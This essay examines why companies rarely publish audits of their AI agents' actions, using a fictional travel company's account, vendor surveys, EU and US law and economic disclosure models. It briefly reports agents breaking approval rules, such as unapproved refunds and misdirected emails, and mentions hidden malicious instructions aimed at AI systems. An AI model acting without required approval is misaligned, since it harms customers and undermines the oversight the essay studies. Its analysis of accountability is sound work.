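The same company could instead have published this statement: "Our AI agent works with a human in the loop. We log 99.9% of its actions and review them regularly. We have had no serious incidents, and our controls are independently certified."

| Item | The vague statement | The fictional account |
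|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents and actions | No named agent, period or total | Clear, including the change of model |
| 2. Policy | None | Clear, though reviewers need judgement to apply rule 2 |
| 3. Records | A log, with no writer named | Strong, since other companies keep two of the three comparison records |
| 4. Completeness | A percentage, with no sign of how the company got it | Strong, but the 15 unexplained actions need following up |
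| 5. Review | "Regularly" | A proper random sample, though only employees read all of it |
| 6. Reviewer's error rate | None | Informative for violations like the invented ones |
| 7. Violations | No "serious" ones, with no definition of serious | Clear denominators, but no comparison of the two models |
| 8. Changes | None | Specific, though too recent to show an effect |
| 9. Outside check | A certificate of unknown scope | Relevant to agent actions, but only limited assurance |
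| 10. Gaps | None | Customers learn that nobody checked the hotel forms |
| 11. Dates | None | Clear, and easy to hold the company to |

Every sentence of the vague statement could be true of the same quarter. There was a human in the loop, but supervisors had to approve only 2,400 of the 400,000 actions, or 0.6%. The log contained 99.9% of the actions, which a hurried reader may mistake for the share that followed the policy. The company could decide that none of the 41 violations it knew of was serious, and its certificate might cover the security of its website.

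A reader can use the account to estimate the number of violations that nobody found. At a rate of 0.3%, there would be about 1,200 violations of rules 1 and 2 in the quarter. The reviewers caught only 85% of the invented cases, so the better estimate is about 1,400, with a range of roughly 800 to 2,500 from sampling error alone. Customers reported 23 violations, so if the company had relied on complaints, it would have known about fewer than one in fifty.

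A careful client should ask about the account's weaknesses. The seller replaced the model halfway through the quarter, and the company doesn't report how many of the 12 violations came before the change. With so few violations, the split would probably have shown little, but it would have been easy to publish. A median of 23 days is also slow for emails that expose personal details, because by then the recipient has almost certainly read them.

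### Warning signs

A credible account gives the number of actions to which a rule applied, because a percentage without that denominator can make almost any result look good. The six unapproved refunds were 0.25% of the refunds that needed approval but only 0.0015% of all the agent's actions. The travel company could advertise that 99.998% of its agent's actions had every approval they needed. That would be true, but mostly because the agent sent hundreds of thousands of emails that needed no approval.

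The phrase "human in the loop" means little without an approval record. A company that keeps one can report how many requests people received and how many they refused. The travel company's supervisors refused about 5% of 2,524 requests, so at least some of them were reading what they received. If they had refused none, the agent might have been excellent or the supervisors careless. Refusals don't prove the supervisors were careful, but a company that can't produce the numbers probably doesn't keep the record.

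A report of zero incidents should include the sample size and the reviewers' error rate. Suppose the travel company had read 400 random actions instead of 4,000, with the same reviewers. If those reviewers found violations in 0.3% of actions on average, they would have had about a 30% chance of finding none in the smaller sample. Less careful reviewers would have been even more likely to find none. The company should also define "incident", because counting only cases that led to a complaint or a loss leaves out violations that nobody outside the company noticed.

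Some problems appear only when a reader compares one account with the next. The violation rate may fall because the company rewrote the policy, moved a troublesome task to another agent, or stopped counting a type of action. Readers can spot such changes by checking the version number and the totals. If the travel company's next account covers 330,000 actions and no longer mentions booking changes, customers should ask why those are missing before they credit the company for a lower rate.

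## Why few organisations publish

The travel company is fictional, and real companies rarely publish such detailed accounts. There are at least six possible explanations. Surveys and legal texts document many of the conditions behind them, such as how few companies can trace what an agent did. But the surveys cover what companies can do, not why they don't publish, so any explanation of their motives is partly inference.

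### There may be little to report

A company must be able to audit its AI agents before it can publish an audit, and surveys published in 2026 suggest that many can't. Most of the surveys' sponsors, however, sell products or credentials meant to address the problem. The largest survey is by ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells credentials in AI audit and risk. Two more come from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit. Strata Identity paid for the first and helped write the questionnaire. Aembit did the same for the second, which the Alliance described in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Both firms sell software that controls what agents can access.

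Mitchell (2026) covers a survey by Pathlock, which sells governance software, in *Pathlock warns of widening AI governance gap in firms*. Stojan (2026) includes one by Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*. The accounting firm Grant Thornton published its own survey in *The AI proof gap* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
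| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in audit, security and related fields | 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident; 27% had little or none |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | 285 IT and security professionals | 28% could reliably trace agent actions to a person or system everywhere; 84% doubted they could pass an audit of agent behaviour or access controls |
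| Cloud Security Alliance, for Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | 68% couldn't clearly tell agent activity from human activity |
| Pathlock, in Mitchell | 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers | 52% couldn't verify agent actions across systems; 13% could investigate a flagged action in real time |
| Arkose, in Stojan | 300 enterprise leaders | 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent caused an incident |
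| Grant Thornton | 950 senior business leaders | 78% were not strongly confident that their company would pass an outside audit of its AI governance at 90 days' notice |

Small differences in wording change what these figures mean. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports Aembit's result as 68% who could not "very clearly" distinguish agent actions. The Alliance's headline drops the word "very", and Stojan's article says 68% cannot reliably distinguish these actions in logs. Someone who can distinguish them fairly well would fit the description in *AI Agent Overload* but not the one in Stojan's article.

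TechIntelPro's *TrueFoundry* (2026) reports a survey by a seller of AI infrastructure, in which 76% of enterprises lacked unified logging across models and agent workflows. Its headline goes further, claiming that 76% can't audit their AI systems. The online shop also lacks a unified log, but its auditor can still match payments with approvals by order number.

Some reports also cite figures without naming the source. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026) cites an unnamed survey in which most organisations couldn't verify their agents' actions and more than a third had put agents into finance and accounting. Pathlock's figures were 52% and 36%, so IDC's unnamed survey is probably Pathlock's, and counting both would overstate the evidence.

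Even so, surveys with different sponsors and questions support the same conclusion. ISACA's is the most persuasive because of its size, though it asked about AI systems in general, which include chatbots that take no actions. According to Compare the Cloud's *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential as oversight lags AI adoption* (2026), 42% of the 681 European respondents were confident they could explain a serious incident, but only 11% were completely confident.

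The same surveys also provide evidence against this explanation. In the Strata survey, 28% of the 285 organisations, or about 80, say they can trace agent actions everywhere. In Grant Thornton's survey, 74% of companies that had fully integrated AI were strongly confident of passing an audit, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*. If inability were the only obstacle, companies like these should have published a noticeable number of accounts of how they audit their agents.

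Some organisations may be overconfident about what they can see. TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance survey* reports that 68% of respondents had high confidence in their view of their agents, while 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least half were confident and had also discovered unknown agents. Each discovery means that earlier counts of agent actions were too low, even if it resulted from a thorough search. Many companies probably publish nothing because they are unable to, but this is a weaker explanation for the best-equipped ones.

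### The law rarely requires it

The EU AI Act comes closest to covering ordinary companies, but its duty is to keep records. According to *Article 26*, a page in the European Commission's guide to the Act, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, monitor the system and report serious incidents to its provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. The article doesn't require deployers to publish logs or audit findings. If a company deletes its logs after six months, an annual audit could check only the second half of the year.

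Many agents fall outside these duties, which apply from December 2027 at the earliest and only to the uses and products named in the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, lists uses including filtering job applications, scoring people's credit and pricing life or health insurance, and products including lifts and medical devices. An agent that rejects job applicants would be covered, but the shop's refund agent normally wouldn't be.

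Few people are allowed to see the logs that companies keep. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must give an authority access to the logs it controls after a reasoned request, and the authority must treat them as confidential (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). Authorities should also protect trade secrets and confidential business information (European Commission, *Recital 167*).

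The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, gives the Commission's AI Office power to enter business premises and copy records. This power covers systems built into very large platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It is therefore more likely to apply to an AI developer with its own agent product than to a law firm that bought one. None of these provisions lets a person harmed by an agent obtain the log.

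The American state laws require publication, but they don't cover most companies that use agents, and they don't require an account of how agents are audited. California's SB 53 makes large developers of frontier models publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, which could include their use of agents. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), developers submit these summaries confidentially, and the law exempts the assessment reports from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, with a summary sent to the attorney general that was also exempt from public-records requests. The legislature dropped the audit requirement.

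New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which describes the text before its final amendment, notes that the act doesn't regulate deployers as a separate group. The Illinois audit law and the White House Accord also concern developers.

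Financial supervisors want firms to control their agents, but mainly so that the firms can answer to supervisors. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, suggests that firms track what their agents do and decide where a person should step in. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents, and these also concern a bank's internal controls. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's media and technology regulator released in January 2026, applies to companies more widely. It recommends limits on what agents can do, human accountability and ongoing monitoring, but it is voluntary and doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

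These texts provide good evidence that companies have no legal duty to publish their agent audits, but this doesn't explain why companies choose not to. Many publish AI strategies and pay for security certificates that no law requires, so something else must make agent audits less attractive to publish.

### A precise statement can turn out to be false

A company that publicly states "a person approves every external email" takes a legal risk that a company with no stated practice avoids. Under Zhao's rules, a single breach contradicts such a claim, though Zhao notes that this verdict doesn't by itself decide liability. Still, a customer's lawyer who obtained the logs in a lawsuit would need only one unapproved email to show that the statement was wrong.

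Regulators have already acted on false statements about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, whose voice product takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had told investors that the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, when most orders needed human help. That case is close to agent oversight because the false statement was about how much people were involved.

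Published error rates carry the same risk. The Texas attorney general settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a severe error rate of less than one in 100,000 for software that summarises hospital patients' records. The attorney general considered the figure probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said the detector was 53% accurate on general text.

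The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached, shows why a lawyer might prefer a vague statement. SolarWinds had described its passwords and access controls in a security statement on its website. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed a fraud claim about that statement to proceed, but dismissed claims about the company's blog posts and press releases, which were too general for investors to rely on. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. By the judge's reasoning, a company whose statement turns out to be wrong is safer if it wrote "we review our agents regularly" than if it wrote "we checked 4,000 actions and found 12 violations".

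However, the regulators objected because these companies' statements did not match the facts, not because the companies had accurately disclosed their failures. A company that publishes its sample, its reviewers' error rate and the known gaps in its audits is less likely to mislead readers. The harder problem is that an accurate account may contain admissions. If the travel company's agent emailed one customer's details to another, European data-protection law may require the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. Publishing a count of such emails could prompt the regulator to ask about each one and customers to seek compensation.

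Legal advice on agents gives companies a reason to keep records but less reason to release them. Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) tells companies that an auditable record can help show a regulator that they acted reasonably. It warns that a company without such documents may look as if it considered the issues only after an incident. A company gets both benefits without publishing the record. It is plausible that lawyers have stopped deployers from publishing, but this is an inference. The nearest direct evidence concerns a developer, OpenAI, where lawyers reportedly shaped the internal review of break-ins by its agents.

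### It may help attackers

Publishing how a company detects bad agent actions could help someone misuse the agent. Attackers already try to misuse AI systems. Detections of longer malicious instructions hidden in material that these systems read rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, according to Stojan's summary of research by the security firm Check Point.

Regulators and lawmakers have accepted in related areas that disclosure can help attackers. The SEC reduced the detail required by its 2023 cybersecurity disclosure rules before adopting them, partly because commenters feared that attackers would use it. New York's RAISE Act lets developers redact their transparency reports to protect cybersecurity if they justify the redaction and keep a record of it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

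But security is a reason to withhold only particular details, and it doesn't justify publishing nothing. The hardest detail to decide on is the reviewer's catch rate for each kind of violation, because a fraudster could learn from it, for example, that reviewers notice only 40% of refunds based on a plausible false story. The shop could publish the overall rate and give the breakdown to its auditor.

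### It may expose customers and employees

An agent's log holds details about employees as well as customers, such as the name of the supervisor who approved a refund or the instructions someone typed. In the Aembit survey, 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity. An auditor at one of those organisations might have to read the employee's own messages to work out which ones the agent sent.

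Employees do worry that management will read their messages, though the evidence comes from AI projects in general, not from agent audits. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that Amazon's cloud business held with 154 executives. At one hospital group, a doctor assumed that an AI project meant management was reading his messages. It wasn't, but staff needed a year with the system before they trusted it to look for patterns across the organisation and leave personal content alone. Organisations that used salary data, personnel decisions or private communications removed identifying details before any AI processed the material.

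Privacy is also a good reason not to publish an agent's log, and in small teams it may justify leaving out some totals. If a shop has only two supervisors who approve refunds, publishing how many requests each one refused would in effect make their performance reviews public. A company with hundreds of reviewers can publish its total number of refusals without identifying anyone.

### Buyers can ask in private

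Business customers may not need a public account, because they can question the seller directly before they sign. A large client can demand a SOC 2 report, send a questionnaire or insist on its own auditor. Zhao advises buyers to have sellers state each claim in a form an auditor can check, name who writes each record, and say whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain those records. A seller that satisfies its largest clients this way has less to gain from publishing.

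Under a confidentiality agreement, a seller can show a client details it would never publish, including individual cases. But a client who learns that 2 of 25 sampled refunds had no approval usually can't warn anyone else. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to get such answers, and each one that tries has to repeat the same work.

People who deal with an agent without buying anything are even worse off. Someone who receives a misdirected email has no contract under which to ask questions, and may not know whom to ask. Arkose, which sells ways to identify AI agents, reports that in traffic it classified as legitimate, 97.7% of agent sessions carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. It is well documented that business customers can ask sellers privately, but not how many ask about agent actions or how many sellers stay silent in public because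 private answers are available.

### When silence looks bad and when it doesn't

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if disclosure costs nothing and readers can verify it, firms should end up disclosing nearly everything, because readers will assume that a silent firm has something to hide.

Suppose five travel companies use agents, and each knows how often its agent breaks the rules. A business client who also knew this would pay €100,000 a year for the best company's service, and €80,000, €60,000, €40,000 and €20,000 for the others. If nobody publishes, the client can't tell them apart and pays each the average, €60,000. The best company can get €100,000 by publishing, so it does. The average of the remaining four is then €50,000, so the second company gains by publishing too. The third publishes when the average falls to €40,000, and the fourth when it falls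 to €30,000. The client then knows that the one company that hasn't published is the worst.

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed how a cost of disclosure stops this process. Suppose publishing costs €25,000, which might include an auditor's fee, legal risk and losses from helping competitors.

| Company | Value to an informed client | Income if publishing is free | Income if publishing costs €25,000 |
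|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100,000 | €100,000, publishes | €75,000 after the cost, publishes |
| B | €80,000 | €80,000, publishes | €55,000 after the cost, publishes |
| C | €60,000 | €60,000, publishes | €40,000, silent |
| D | €40,000 | €40,000, publishes | €40,000, silent |
| E | €20,000 | €20,000, silent | €40,000, silent |

If every company again starts out silent, A and B still publish. Company C stays silent because publishing would leave it with only €35,000 after the cost, less than the €40,000 it gets by staying silent with D and E. C is an average company that found publishing too expensive, so its silence is weak evidence of how well its agent behaves. If the cost rose to €55,000, even company A would stay silent.

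Ronald Dye identified another obstacle in 1985, which is that readers may not know whether a silent firm has anything to disclose. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each of the five values, and only one of each pair has audited its agent. Publishing is free again. The audited companies worth €100,000, €80,000 and €60,000 publish. The other seven stay silent, five because they have no results and two because their results are poor. Their average value is about €51,400, so the audited company worth €20,000 gets more than twice what it would get by publishing. The client can't value it at less without doing the same to companies that never audited their agents.

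Dye's case resembles the current market for agents. Surveys suggest that a large share of companies can't trace what their agents did, so a reader has good reason to believe that a silent company has no audit results. Companies with bad results can stay silent and benefit from that belief. The theory also suggests that a company that expects a poor result may prefer not to audit at all, so that it has nothing to hide if a client asks.

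The theory also assumes that readers can verify what a company publishes. Anyone can write "99.9% of actions logged", so a careful company gains little from an accurate figure unless an outsider checks it, and the outsider's fee adds to the cost of publishing. The theory further assumes that readers are suspicious enough when a company publishes nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people often weren't suspicious enough. Participants who received no information guessed that the hidden result was better than it was, and participants who had poor results to report took advantage of this by withholding them.

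Under this theory, the six explanations work together for agents. Legal exposure, attackers and privacy give companies more reasons not to publish. Companies also gain less from publishing when they answer clients privately, because the largest clients already know which company is best. Because some companies are unable to publish, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company is unable or unwilling. There is also no legal duty to publish. Nobody has measured these effects for agent audits, so their relative size is unknown.

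### What happened when the law required publication

If cost and uncertainty are the main obstacles, a legal duty to publish should help, but experience elsewhere suggests it helps only if the law makes clear who must publish and what.

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Before using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias and must publish a summary of the results, including how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law also requires.

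Fewer than one employer in twenty published an audit report, but this doesn't show that the others broke the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a report might use no tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues named their paper after this problem. It is the same obstacle Dye described, but here the law itself creates it.

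Enforcement did little to resolve it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department in charge. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had also received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising, since rejected applicants can rarely tell that software was involved.

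The EU's Digital Services Act leaves much less doubt about which companies must publish an audit report, because the European Commission designates the platforms by name. A missing report would therefore be obvious. The Commission designated the first 19 platforms in April 2023, and audit reports began to appear in late 2024. They included findings that platforms had failed to meet particular duties, which few companies would have disclosed voluntarily.

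The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules also specify who must publish, covering nearly all companies that file annual reports with the agency. Each company must describe how it manages cybersecurity risks and who oversees this work, but the rules don't require figures on how well the work is done. A company can comply by naming a committee and a security framework, without saying how many attacks its controls missed.

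| Rule | Who decides which companies must publish | What they must publish |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In practice, each employer | Test results in figures |
| EU Digital Services Act | The European Commission, by name | The auditor's report, with limited redactions |
| SEC cybersecurity rules | The SEC, for nearly all companies that report to it | A description of processes and oversight |

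A duty to publish agent audits could easily repeat the weakness of Local Law 144, because companies disagree about what an agent is. In the Strata survey, the Cloud Security Alliance saw signs of this confusion in respondents' estimates of how many agents they had. If each company decided for itself, a firm with a high error rate could avoid publishing it by calling its agent a workflow tool. Lawmakers could define agents by what the software does, such as sending messages or moving money without a person performing each step.

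They could also require every covered company to state each year whether it audited its agents, even if the answer is no. A company with poor results could then no longer pass for one that had not audited its agents, which is the concealment Dye described. A large client could require the same statement in its next contract without waiting for a law, and reserve the right to publish it.
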